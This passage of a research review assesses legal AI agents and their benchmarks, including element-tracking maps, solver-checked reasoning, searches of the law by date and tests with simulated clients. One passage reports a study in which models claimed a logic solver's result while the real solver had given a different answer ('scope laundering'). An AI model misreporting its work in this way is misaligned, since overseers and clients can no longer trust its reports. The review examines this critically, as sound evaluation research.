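| Map, fixed rules | 0.780 | 1.000 | 4.66 | 11.64 |
| Map, fixed rules, no stopping check | 0.780 | 1.000 | 4.66 | 11.64 |
| No map | 0.000 | 0.600 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Three fixed rounds | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
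| Five fixed rounds | 0.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 | 13.00 |
| Seven fixed rounds | 0.000 | 1.000 | 7.00 | 18.00 |

With fixed rules, the agent scored 0.780 because it covered every element in 39 of the 50 cases and none in the other 11. It failed on all eight social-insurance disputes and all three disputes over non-compete clauses, which restrict where people may work after they leave a job. In these cases it searched for the full seven rounds and collected 21 items per case.

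Cheng and colleagues then ran the 11 hard cases again with different limits on the number of rounds. Coverage with fixed rules stayed at zero with one, two, three, five and seven rounds. Another model, Qwen-Plus, reached coverage of 0.545 with one round and 1.000 with two. More searching did not help the rules, while a model needed only about six items to cover the same cases. Both used the same map and collection, so the difference probably came from how the model worded its queries. The researchers picked these cases because the rules had failed on them, so the comparison shows where the rules fail but doesn't measure how much better a model is in general.

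They also measured the effect of carrying on too long, using a version in which Qwen-Plus could not conclude until it had used all its rounds. With a limit of seven rounds, its use of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) rose from about 2,200 to 8,500 and its running time from 18 to 56 seconds, while coverage stayed at 1.000.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues generated four more samples of 30 cases. Qwen-Plus covered everything in all four, in about three rounds, while the fixed rules scored between 0.533 and 0.733, which corresponds to full coverage in 16 to 22 of the 30 cases. The rules were probably failing on the same two kinds of dispute each time, and some samples contained more of them. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' view that the rules are unstable, and it fits the numbers. If each success took four rounds and each failure seven, as in the main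 test, the average number of rounds would exactly match the reported average in every sample.

### How much the coverage scores prove

The comparison between coverage of 1.000 with a map and 0.000 without one is close to meaningless. Systems without a map keep no status for any element, so the program has nothing to count and their coverage is zero whatever they find. The three-round system collected eight items per case, slightly more than the 7.08 of the best MAP-Law version, and those items may have included all the law the client needed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future tests match the evidence from such systems to the elements afterwards.

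For the systems with a map, the program's own matcher scores coverage. The same matcher decides whether the agent may stop, so the coverage score is not an independent check on the agent. The researchers call the matcher lightweight and warn that it may credit too much or too little in realistic legal texts. On the hard cases, the fixed rules scored 1.000 for evidence validity and 0.000 for coverage, meaning that every item the agent retrieved was linked to some element but no element was covered. Either the items were relevant in wording but useless in substance, or the matcher failed to recognise good evidence. The reported scores do not show which.

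Cheng and colleagues also ran the main test with four models: DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. All four had coverage of 1.000 and averaged 3.36 rounds and 7.08 evidence items. They differed only in cost and speed, with running times from 18 to 60 seconds. The researchers conclude that the structure matters more than the choice of model once the model is competent. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that the test was too easy, because four models from different companies would rarely behave so similarly on a task that left them real choices. The cases come from a handful of templates and the collection is simulated, so any reasonable query may find the same provisions. A test on which every model gets full marks cannot show which design is better, or how well the design would work on a harder case.

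The experiments did little to test the stopping rule. Removing its coverage and gain conditions from the fixed-rule version changed none of the reported figures, and neither did setting the low-gain threshold anywhere between 0 and 0.08. On the hard cases, the fixed-rule version kept searching for seven rounds, so marginal gain cannot have stayed below the threshold for two rounds in a row. The gain score apparently registered progress in cases where coverage never rose above zero. The run with Qwen-Plus showed that stopping early saves money, but not whether the saving came from the formula or from the model's own decision to conclude.

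The results also suggest that the agent never asked the client anything. In the main test, there were three evidence items for every round except one: 3 × (3.36 − 1) = 7.08. The same relation holds, within rounding, in all four extra samples. This would happen if every round before the last was a statute search that returned three items, and the last was the conclusion. A question to the client would use up a round without returning three statutes. It is plausible that the agent asked no questions, because the instructions tell the model to ask for clarification only when the query is too ambiguous to proceed.

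If this reading is right, the test measured legal research but not the questioning of the client. Full coverage would then mostly show that the agent had found a provision about each element. An agent that has heard only a short opening query can find law that mentions twelve months' service, but it cannot know whether Dana has served that long.

None of these scores measures the quality of the advice. The agent writes a final response in every run, but nobody graded it, and the results do not show whether the agent found the key statutes listed for each case. Cheng and colleagues call the study a small synthetic pilot limited to Chinese labour law, and say that its scores should not be read as legal correctness. They want future work to calibrate the matching with experts, verify citations and have lawyers review the results.

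A program can use a list of elements to direct a search, and a model working from that list found matching material in disputes where fixed rules found none. This supports the narrower claim that an explicit state makes an agent easier to control. Showing that it also leads to better answers would require a test against answers from outside the system.

### Grading element tracking against court outcomes

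Tu and colleagues ran such a test with JusticeAgent. They took 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 for the final evaluation. JusticeAgent assigns each element of the offence to a separate agent, which examines recordings, images and documents and may assert only what a tool's output or an attributed fact supports. When no element is open, another agent writes the judgment, which must cite a finding for every element the statute requires. The program sends back any judgment that lacks one of these citations.

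The researchers used four measures, including the exact charge and the exact sentence, to compare the results with the courts' decisions. With a modest open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the full system averaged 80.9 per cent. Without the element graph, the average fell by 10.2 points, to 70.7 per cent. For each case, lawyers had also written a deliberately flawed judgment that relied on unsupported grounds. Without the graph, the share of outputs closest to this judgment rose from 5.5 to 13.3 per cent, or from 7 cases to 17.

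This is much better evidence than MAP-Law's coverage scores, because the courts' decisions did not come from the system. There is still some doubt about the cause. Removing the graph probably also removes much of the careful work on each element, so the benefit may come from that extra work rather than from having a record people can read. The sample is small, and JusticeAgent's lead over the best rival systems is within the margin of error. The model also matters a great deal, since GPT-5.6 averaged 91.0 per cent with no element graph. Strong models may still benefit from the full system. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the exact charge in 78.1 per cent of cases alone and in 93.8 per cent with the full system.

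JusticeAgent's task is also easier than a consultation agent's in one respect. It receives a finished case file and the candidate statutes, so it does not have to gather facts from a client who might leave something out.

### Stopping well without a list of elements

An agent can also learn when to stop without keeping a list of elements. In *Legal-R1*, Pang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide after each search whether to look for statutes, look for precedents or stop. A separate model then writes the answer. Training rewarded the small model for correct final answers and for evidence that supported them, and penalized it for repeated searching.

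On LawBench, a Chinese legal test, this system scored 57.4 with the benchmark's standard marking. A version that had to search exactly once scored 54.0, and one that had to search three times scored 54.7. When another model did the marking, the system's lead over the three-search version shrank to 1.2 points. Pang and colleagues point out that the fixed versions also used different instructions, so not all of the difference comes from stopping at the right time. Across LawBench and a second benchmark, the system averaged between one and two searches for simple knowledge questions and three or four for reasoning and consultation.

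So adapting the amount of searching to the case seems to improve answers somewhat even without an element list. This weakens one argument for MAP-Law, since some of the benefit of coverage-driven searching may come simply from not fixing the number of rounds. Unlike MAP-Law, though, Legal-R1 has no row for "twelve months' service" that a lawyer could reopen, and no score that a firm could set a limit on. People can read its queries and the model's notes, but the trained model judges internally whether the evidence is sufficient.

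*From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month before MAP-Law, presents JURISMA, a system that falls between these designs. JURISMA turns the client's query into a graph of people, events, claims and legal questions, and gives this graph to the model that drafts the answer. A manager agent then checks whether the draft is clear and cites enough law, and sends it back for revision up to five times. The graph is explicit, but it contains only what the client said and what the model inferred from it, with no independent list of what the law requires. If Dana never mentions agency work and the model does not infer it, the graph will not show that anything is missing.

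### Finding the facts a client leaves out

Clients leave out many details that matter to their cases. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 16 students the facts of real civil cases for two minutes each and asked them to write to a legal assistant from memory. The eight law students included 86.6 per cent of the details that decided the disputes, while the eight without legal training included 68.1 per cent. Most clients also lack legal training, and someone upset about losing a job may leave out more than a student who has just read a summary.

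One way to test how an agent handles missing facts is to remove known facts and see whether it notices. *Thomson* (2026) includes a test in which a goat has injured two farmhands, but the query omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies. A judge model compares the gaps that the tested model names with a preset list, and penalises missing a gap more than naming an unnecessary one. This would be a useful check on MAP-Law's missing-evidence notes, because the list of correct answers does not come from the agent's own matcher. However, it does not test whether the model can fill the gaps.

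*InfoGatherer* (2026), which also appeared before MAP-Law, describes an agent that does ask the client questions. It works on American bar-exam questions with some facts removed, and a simulated client reveals those facts only when asked. The agent records how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer, rather than tracking elements. It can also assign belief to a group of answers when the evidence does not separate them. For instance, if a source says only that an owner "may" be liable, the agent can record that liability is still uncertain. It then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It answers once its confidence in one option reaches 0.85, and declines to answer if it has not reached that level after 15 turns.

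With the small model gpt-5-nano, InfoGatherer answered 66.5 per cent of 211 questions correctly, after about six turns on average. The same model scored 17.1 per cent when it decided for itself whether to ask or answer, and it usually answered after two or three turns. Replacing the retrieved legal documents with text the model wrote itself lowered InfoGatherer's score only to 64.1 per cent, so most of the advantage seems to come from tracking what is unknown. The size of the advantage varies. With a larger model, Qwen3 32B, InfoGatherer scored 64.3 per cent and another method of planning questions scored 60.8.

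These results support the general idea that an agent should represent its uncertainty explicitly and use it to decide when to stop. But InfoGatherer applies its threshold of 0.85 to confidence in a whole answer, while MAP-Law applies the same number to the share of elements with support. InfoGatherer also needs a list of possible answers in advance, which an exam question provides, with four options, but Dana's situation does not. And a lawyer can correct "twelve months' service: supported" more easily than a belief of 0.62 spread over two outcomes.

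Zhang and colleagues measured the value of asking questions in a more realistic setting. They started from 432 Chinese civil judgments and had a model write two consultations for each, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Legal experts checked and corrected both. Ten models then had to identify the missing facts, ask a simulated client about them and predict whether the court had granted each claim in full, in part or not at all. The researchers scored agreement with the court on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

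Claude Opus 5 did best. It scored 0.431 with only the incomplete consultation, 0.518 after asking up to three rounds of questions, and 0.646 with the complete consultation. Asking questions recovered less than half of the score lost to the missing facts. Two of the ten models did slightly worse after asking questions.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues prepared some dialogues in which the questions brought out the decisive facts and others in which they did not. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 with the first kind and 0.386 with the second, which was lower than its score with no questions at all. The two other models in this test showed the same pattern. An agent that asks Dana three irrelevant questions may therefore give her worse advice than one that asks none.

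A map of elements should help here, because it shows the agent which facts could still change the outcome. *LexPilot* did not test this idea, since its models had only a prompt telling them to ask when something important was missing. Running a MAP-Law agent on the same cases would test it, provided the agent asked questions and the researchers scored its predictions against the court's decision. *DLawBench* (2026) could also test it, since it grades fact-gathering and legal reasoning across whole consultations. In either test, an agent could no longer do well just by finding a statute that contains the right words.

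## Checking legal searches and legal inferences step by step

A map of legal elements like MAP-Law's can show that an agent found a statute for each element, but not whether the statute was in force on the relevant date or whether the conclusion follows from it. Two other designs make these parts of the work explicit. The SAT-Graph API restricts how an agent searches the law, and L4L uses a solver to check the agent's inferences.

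### Finding the law as it stood on a given date

Similarity search handles amended laws badly. Two versions of a provision may differ by only a word or two, so they are about equally close to any query, and the search may return either. After the legislature raised the service threshold, an agent could easily retrieve the old one for Dana.

*Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, October 2025) proposes a stricter way for agents to search the law. It builds on de Martim's earlier work, which stores the law as a graph of linked records. Each provision has a permanent identifier and a separate record for every version. Each record gives the dates when its version was in force and links to the legislative act that created that version and to any act that ended it.

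The agent must query this graph through a new interface, the SAT-Graph API, which is a fixed set of operations. Each operation accepts certain types of input, such as an identifier or a date. If the model wrote its own database queries instead, it could leave out the date and get outdated text without any error message.

De Martim illustrates the design with the question of what the opening paragraph (the *caput*) of Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution said on 20 May 2001. The paragraph lists social rights, such as education, health and work. An amendment of February 2000 added housing ("a moradia") to the list and changed nothing else. The agent answers the question in three calls.

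| Operation | Input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| resolveItemReference | "Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution" | Ranked list of possible provisions, each with a confidence score |
| getValidVersions | Identifier of the chosen provision; 20 May 2001 | The version in force on that date, which includes housing |
| getVersionTextUnits | Identifier of that version; Portuguese; official text | The wording |

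The first call is probabilistic. It matches the user's words to a provision and may rank the wrong one first, so the agent can ask the user to clarify if the scores are low. The other two calls are deterministic, so the same inputs and graph always give the same result. The model is also probabilistic when it plans the calls and when it writes the answer from the retrieved text.

If the user then asks which amendment added housing, the agent can retrieve every version of the paragraph, find the first one that contains "moradia", and follow its link to the act that created it.

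The system can log every call with its inputs and outputs. A reviewer can then tell whether the agent picked the wrong provision, used the wrong date, or misreported the right text. The second operation accepts another date, to show the records as they stood on that date. A reviewer could use it to find out which threshold the database showed on the day the agent advised Dana, even if someone corrected the entry later.

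This protection has a gap because the date in the second operation is optional and defaults to today. If the agent omits it, the system returns the current wording of Article 6 and reports no error, which is the kind of silent mistake de Martim wants to prevent. The mistake would be visible in the log afterwards, and de Martim suggests that a system could reject plans that lack a required date.

Dana's question would also be much harder than the one about Article 6, because she doesn't name a provision. "Can I do anything about being let go?" could match dozens of provisions, so more depends on the probabilistic step. An agent could make only valid calls and still never look for a rule on agency work. Even if it did look, it might not find the answer, which in Dana's case lies in a court decision. De Martim concentrates on legislation and leaves court decisions largely to future work. If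 the graph lacks an amendment, the system will also return the same wrong text every time.

De Martim provides a specification and worked examples but reports no test of the design. A lookup by date plausibly finds the right version more reliably than a similarity search does. How often a model chooses the right provision and the right calls is still unknown.

### Turning a criminal case into constraints

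L4L, formerly called L4M, makes the step from facts to conclusion explicit. In this system from November 2025, Chen and colleagues set a prosecution model instructed to maximise conviction against a defence model instructed to maximise acquittal. The models treat each suspect separately, and a solver checks their claims for contradictions.

The solver, a program called Z3, also needs the law in logical form. Before any case arrives, language models translate the criminal code and official judicial interpretations into rules. The researchers test the rules on real cases and repair those whose results differ greatly from the known outcomes. For each new case, the solver first discards the articles that cannot apply, then tests the clauses of the rest. A judge model receives the solver's result and similar past cases, and writes the verdict, the sentence and the reasons.

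In one worked example, a man sells the drug MDMA for 1,000 yuan. Under a judicial interpretation, more than 20 but less than 100 grams is a "relatively large quantity", which carries a heavier sentence. The solver tries the clauses in order of severity. In simplified form, the check of this clause is:

The clause applies only if the weight is greater than 20 and less than 100. The weight is 6, which contradicts this condition, so the clause does not apply.

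The solver then moves down to the clause for small quantities, which allows up to three years in prison. Chen and colleagues report that L4L moved the recommended sentence to around one year, close to the court's actual sentence, while a model given only a prompt suggested two years.

However, the summary of the case gives the weight as 10 grams, and both the prosecution and the defence model recorded 6. Setting two models against each other doesn't expose a mistake they both make, and the solver couldn't detect this one because it receives only the extracted facts. The mistake does no harm here, since 10 is also below 20. But if both models had recorded 25 grams as 15, the solver would have rejected the correct clause.

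L4L's solver also selects a clause if its conditions are consistent with the facts, which is a weaker test than proving that the conditions are met. If the file doesn't mention the weight, for example, nothing contradicts a weight of 50 grams, so the clause for large quantities passes. Because the solver tries the most severe clause first, the missing fact could count against the defendant unless the system supplies a default value or another constraint rules the clause out.

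A solver proves that a condition holds by showing that its opposite contradicts the facts. Dana's "about a year" is consistent with twelve months' service and also with less, so her third element would pass a consistency check, but a test for proof would leave it open.

In L4L, the user reads the judge model's draft rather than the solver's results directly. The draft refers to the facts and statutes that passed the check, but its text is newly written. The system can export the constraints, but a lawyer would have to compare them with the draft to see whether it reports them correctly.

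### How well L4L did

Chen and colleagues tested their system, published under the name L4M, on three datasets. LeCaRDv2 contains 55,192 Chinese criminal cases, and LEEC contains Chinese criminal judgments with labelled legal elements. The third contains cases whose facts the researchers altered so that different statutes would apply. They compared the system with general models, two Chinese legal models, and a GPT model with retrieval. The table gives the main results.

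| System | General provisions (F1) | Specific provisions (F1) | Sentencing error, own choice of statutes | Sentencing error, correct statutes supplied | Legally valid sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4M | 0.35 | 0.75 | 17.3 months | 12.1 months | 94.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.69 | 16.0 months | 16.3 months | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 19.6 months | 14.9 months | 64.3% |
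| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.70 | 24.7 months | 20.5 months | 93.0% |
| GPT with retrieval | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 months | 24.1 months | 93.0% |

General provisions, such as the rules on surrender and repeat offending, apply across many crimes, while specific provisions define particular offences. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system names wrong provisions or misses right ones.

L4M's clearest advantage is in identifying general provisions, mostly because it named fewer irrelevant ones. Its sentencing results are less impressive. When the systems had to choose the statutes themselves, as they would in practice, Claude 4 Sonnet came closer to the courts' sentences than L4M did. L4M led only when the researchers supplied the correct statutes. The lead they report, 4.1 months, is over Claude 4 Sonnet, but DeepSeek V3 was only 2.8 months behind L4M. On the altered cases, L4M and DeepSeek V3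 were practically tied, correctly predicting 56.3 and 55.9 per cent of the affected statutes.

The researchers also report that removing the solver lowered the score for general provisions to 0.15 and raised the sentencing error to 25.3 months. These figures, and the score for specific provisions, are identical to those of GPT with retrieval, so the version "without the solver" was probably that baseline, which also lacks the rest of L4M's pipeline. If so, the comparison doesn't show how much the solver contributed.

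The same team presented a successor, LexGuard, in May 2026. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks that each translated statute must pass before use. The first is for errors of form, and the second is for rules that are contradictory, empty or too broad. The third runs known cases to see whether they trigger the expected provisions.

They also tested systems on pairs of cases that differ in one respect. The verdict should not change with the defendant's wealth, but it may have to change if an intentional act becomes a negligent one. They report that LexGuard was less sensitive to irrelevant details and better at distinguishing similar statutes. One of their measures counts any change of answer as a success, even from one wrong answer to another, so it means little without their separate measure of whether the statutes were correct. A similar test would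 suit a consultation agent. Its answer on Dana's third element should change if her service rises from eleven months to thirteen, but not if she drove a forklift instead of packing boxes.

### Errors that survive a correct proof

Z3 is sound for the kinds of arithmetic these rules use, meaning that if it reports that a set of formulas is contradictory, they are contradictory. *Closing the Loop* adds that a language model cannot influence this check, because the solver works on the formulas alone. But the guarantee does not cover the translation of the law and the facts into formulas.

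A small experiment shows how such translations go wrong. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to turn four English rules into code and accepted all four results, one of them after three attempts. Three were wrong:

- Under the first rule, anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie had to leave the room. The code ordered everyone out, including a dark-haired woman in a tie.
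- Another rule required a secretary to write down whatever a manager was obliged to do. The code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had even written in a comment that one test should produce no obligation, because Dave was not a manager, and the code produced one anyway.
- The last rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away.

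The code ran without errors in all three cases, and Wiles noticed the mistakes only when preparing the paper. The study shows how a motivated reviewer can miss a wrong rule when the code looks plausible and most tests pass. It covers four sentences, one session and a model from January 2024, so it does not establish an error rate for current models.

In Dana's case, a translator might write "more than twelve months" where the statute requires "at least twelve months". Tests with three months and five years of service would pass. Only a worker with exactly twelve months would get the wrong answer, so a reviewer needs tests at the boundary. Someone also has to work out the expected results from the statute, because results taken from the code would repeat its mistakes.

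In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues ran a larger test with real confidentiality agreements. Five newer models had to decide whether a statement followed from a contract clause, contradicted it, or did neither. Each model translated the clause and the statement into logic. The researchers ran the translation through the Z3 solver, and also asked the same model to classify the statement by running the solver itself.

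The actual solver was right in 74.5 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 45.3 per cent with DeepSeek V3.2 and 42.1 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. Both of the lower scores are below the 48 per cent achieved by always choosing the most common label. Many translations would not run, and others contained assumptions that the contract did not support. For example, one translation of a clause about returning materials on request added rules about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the agreement.

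All five models scored higher when they gave the classification themselves, but they often presented an answer as the solver's result when the actual solver gave a different one. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, although the Qwen figure falls to 28.6 per cent without the translations that failed to run. The program surrounding a legal agent should therefore run the solver itself and store the output, rather than rely on the model's report.

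Strict logic can also reject inferences that most lawyers would accept. One clause covered all information "regardless of the way or form" of disclosure. The researchers ruled that this does not strictly imply that spoken information may be confidential, because that requires assuming that speech is a form of disclosure. In this way, they reclassified 71 statements as undecided that had been classified as following from the contract. A solver that leaves such points open is useful if a lawyer then decides whether to accept the assumption, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Dana has no lawyer, so she would only learn that her claim is undecided.

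A mathematical proof about a whole agent system has the same limit. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design for work such as medical billing, in which agents propose changes and a central program accepts only those that follow fixed rules. For example, if the budget is $100,000, two agents cannot spend $45,000 and $60,000 at the same time. Sterling proves that the system always follows its rules, but acknowledges that it will also enforce a badly specified one. The proof is strong evidence of control, but it does not show that the rules match the law.

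### Wrong answers and abstentions in tax cases

Tax is a good area for measuring these errors because many questions have a single numerical answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 invented cases, using nine sections of American tax law that had been edited to remove ambiguity. Each model either calculated the tax directly or translated the law and the facts into a program for a solver. If the program failed to run properly within ten seconds, the system abstained. In some versions, the system worked through each case twice and abstained unless the answers agreed.

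The researchers also estimated what the mistakes would cost. They counted any overpayment in full and a 20 per cent penalty on large underpayments. For each abstention, they counted $270, the average cost of filing a tax return in the United States.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
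| o3, solver twice | 65 | 9 | 26 | $78 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, direct twice | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
| GPT-5, solver | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct twice | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 |
| DeepSeek-R1, solver | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 |

The solver helped o3 a great deal. For the other two models, much of the benefit seems to come from being able to abstain. Calculating twice gave GPT-5 fewer wrong answers and 20 more correct ones than the solver did. The solver still had the lower estimated cost for GPT-5, because cost depends on the size of the errors as well as their number, but the estimate for calculating twice is very uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1, calculating twice gave more correct answers and a lower cost than the solver did.

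The system abstains when the code fails, so an abstention does not indicate legal doubt. All 15 of o3's wrong answers came from programs that ran and returned a result. The solver gets every case right when people translate both the law and the facts by hand, because the dataset's creators calculated the correct answers that way. Its wrong answers therefore come from the models' translations. Results improved greatly when Jurayj and colleagues gave the models a human translation of the statutes and similar cases to copy from.

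This suggests translating each law once, carefully, and using the model only to extract the facts. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested a version in which Claude Opus 4.7 translated the rules once and four other models extracted the facts of each case without seeing the full rules. On airline baggage fees, the three larger models were right in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, while none of the four exceeded 38 per cent when working from the written policy. On a set of workplace conduct rules, where the hard part is judging what happened, the solver gave no consistent advantage.

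On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31 per cent with the solver, up from 10 per cent or less without it. The identical scores are more likely to come from a gap in the translated tax rules than from misread facts. The smallest model was much worse than the others at extracting baggage facts, so the four are unlikely to have misread the tax facts equally often. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps.

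The solver returned exactly one answer to each of the 300 tax questions, and nothing in its output showed which 31 per cent were right. Rewording the questions made little difference to the scores. An agent with a faulty rule can therefore make the same mistake for every client, even if its answers are consistent and every step is logged. Checking the translated rules against cases with known answers, as L4L's developers do, would reveal errors on this scale before anyone relied on the system.

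A translation can also leave out facts that matter. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model translate health insurance cover into a single rule, using all the facts on a list fixed in advance and no others. This makes different translations easier to compare, but a fact missing from the list cannot affect the result. If the list for Dana's claim had a field for months of direct employment but none for agency work, the solver would correctly derive from "eleven months" that she had no claim.

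## Why a controlled process does not guarantee correct advice

An agent whose list of facts has no field for agency work may be fully controlled, but its process is unsound, because a careful adviser would have asked Dana about earlier work. Even a sound process can produce wrong advice, because a careful adviser may lack a fact that nobody could reasonably have discovered.

### Sound and unsound processes

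A sound or unsound process can produce correct or incorrect advice, which gives four possible combinations. In these versions of Dana's case, agency time counts towards the twelve months only if the work was the same.

| Process | Advice | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Right | The agent asks for exact dates, finds the decision on agency time, and tells Dana she probably has a claim. |
| Sound | Wrong | The agent does the same and asks whether she signed anything when she left. Dana says no, because she has forgotten a resignation form. |
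| Unsound | Right | The agent treats "about a year" as twelve months and tells her she has a claim. Her agency months, which it never asked about, happen to make this true. |
| Unsound | Wrong | The agent treats "about a year" as twelve months and tells her she has a claim. Her agency job was different work, so she has none. |

The third case is easy to miss because people rarely complain about correct advice. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 850 tasks in Chinese law, includes an example. A couple divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home, went on living together, and later disputed who owned some lottery winnings. A model correctly concluded that each owned half. A judge model without a detailed marking scheme gave the answer 76.5 points out of 80. Under a scheme written by legal experts, the answer got full marks for its conclusion but only 49 points overall, because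 it left out why the couple had divorced, considered whether a receipt was invalid for fraud but not for mistake, and missed one of the relevant statutory articles.

The same pattern appears in the average scores. On case analysis, GPT-5.2 scored 69.9 per cent for conclusions, 60.4 per cent for reasoning and 48.6 per cent for statutes. Shi and colleagues argue that grading conclusions alone hides risks to users, because an answer that is right for poor reasons may fail when the facts change slightly. Their grading scheme may be too strict, though. It gives credit for reasoning only if the steps come in the expected order, and lawyers can sometimes reach the same conclusion through different steps.

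The outcome of a single case also does not prove whether the advice was correct. If a lawyer correctly tells ten clients that each has a 70 per cent chance of winning, about three of them will lose.

### Following the rules to a wrong answer

An agent can start with the wrong list of elements. One case in *DLawBench*, a test of legal consultation published in June 2026, concerns a factory worker who accepted 4,000 yuan for a work injury on the day of leaving hospital. The worker did not know that the employer had applied the day before for official recognition of the injury. Six months later, an assessment found a permanent disability, for which the law provided far more money. The worker believed the settlement was invalid. An appeal court held that invalidity was the wrong legal route but cancelled the settlement as grossly unfair.

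An agent with a list of elements for invalidity could check every item without checking for gross unfairness or the one-year deadline for asking a court to cancel the settlement. One tested model's answer took the invalidity route and also misstated the 4,000 yuan as 40,000. A program could catch the wrong amount by comparing it with the signed agreement, but it would need a different list to catch the wrong route. The courts themselves disagreed about this case, as the first had treated the settlement as voluntary.

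Advice can also be wrong even when the agent accurately records what the client says, because clients forget things, misunderstand what happened to them and sometimes lie. Asking for documents helps only if they exist and the client hands them over. Dana's forgotten resignation form is probably in her employer's files, where neither she nor the agent can see it.

The agent can also mark irrelevant evidence as support. If a program that compares words links a decision on agency workers' holiday pay to Dana's third element, a coverage score like MAP-Law's can rise even though the decision does not help her.

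Finally, the agent can draw a bad conclusion from a correct table. Suppose it records that Dana lost her job five weeks ago and that the limit is three months, then tells her that she has three months left to file. She may miss the deadline as a result. A solver would prevent this arithmetic mistake, but not a poor judgement about whether the employer's reason for dismissing her was fair.

Supervisors can add a check for each of these errors once they know about it. The wrong list and the false story are the hardest to detect from inside the process because the rest of the record may be consistent with them.

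### Testing models on clients who are partly wrong

*DLawBench* is designed to expose such errors. It uses 461 published court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 from American federal courts. Twenty-five legal annotators divided the cases into 5,532 facts and wrote two versions of each, one giving the client's belief in everyday language and the other giving the court's finding. For 3,800 of these facts, the court had corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's version. This share is probably higher than in ordinary practice, because the annotators chose clients whose position the court had at least partly rejected.

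A language model plays the client and knows only the client's version. It plays every case in four styles:

- cooperative clients answer clearly;
- dependent clients are anxious and wait for guidance;
- withdrawn clients give short, evasive answers;
- adversarial clients push back against questions.

The tested model receives the client's opening statement and is told whether Chinese or American law applies. It can talk to the client for up to ten turns, then writes a legal memo. It cannot search the law.

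A panel of three other models judges the conversation and the memo against both versions of the facts and the annotators' lists of questions and legal points for each case. No judge scores models from its own company. The table shows some of the results for the 26 tested models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Facts covered | Listed questions asked | Facts resolved | Issues resolved | Fidelity |
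| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

A fact counts as covered if the memo discusses either the client's version or the court's, so a memo can score well on coverage while repeating the client's mistakes. A fact counts as resolved only if the memo also treats it in line with the court's findings. Issues resolved is the share of the listed legal points that the memo addresses. Fidelity, which is different from faithfulness, is the share of the memo's claims that the conversation or the case facts support.

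GPT-5.5 came first overall. It covered 83.7% of the facts but resolved only 54.1% of the issues. Based on the gap between its two fact scores, its memos included about a quarter of the facts in a form that did not match the court's findings. Grok 4.1 Fast covered more facts than Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked almost as many of the listed questions, but it resolved far fewer issues.

DLawBench also reports the results of six models by area of law. Among the ten Chinese areas, all six had their lowest legal reasoning scores in labour and social security, the field in which MAP-Law reached full element coverage on invented disputes. However, the scores for this field are based on only 21 cases.

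Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients made much less difference. This is a problem for public legal services, since dependent and withdrawn clients need guidance most.

### How reliable the scoring is

The researchers checked the simulated clients and the judges separately. Five people with legal backgrounds read anonymous extracts from the conversations and correctly identified the client's style 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The styles are therefore recognisable, but real clients may not behave in the same way. The researchers note that real people may mix styles or change during a conversation.

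Ten legal experts reviewed 422 yes-or-no decisions about questions asked and issues resolved. The panel agreed with the expert majority on 95.5 per cent of them, while individual experts agreed with each other on 89.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the scores on questions asked and issues resolved. The experts did not check the scores for facts or fidelity, which depend on different judgements.

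A perfect score for issues resolved would show that the memo addressed the points that experts drew from one court's decision, but it would not prove that the advice was right. The score is still a much closer measure of outcome correctness than a count of facts or sources.

### A pay dispute with almost every fact and the wrong claim

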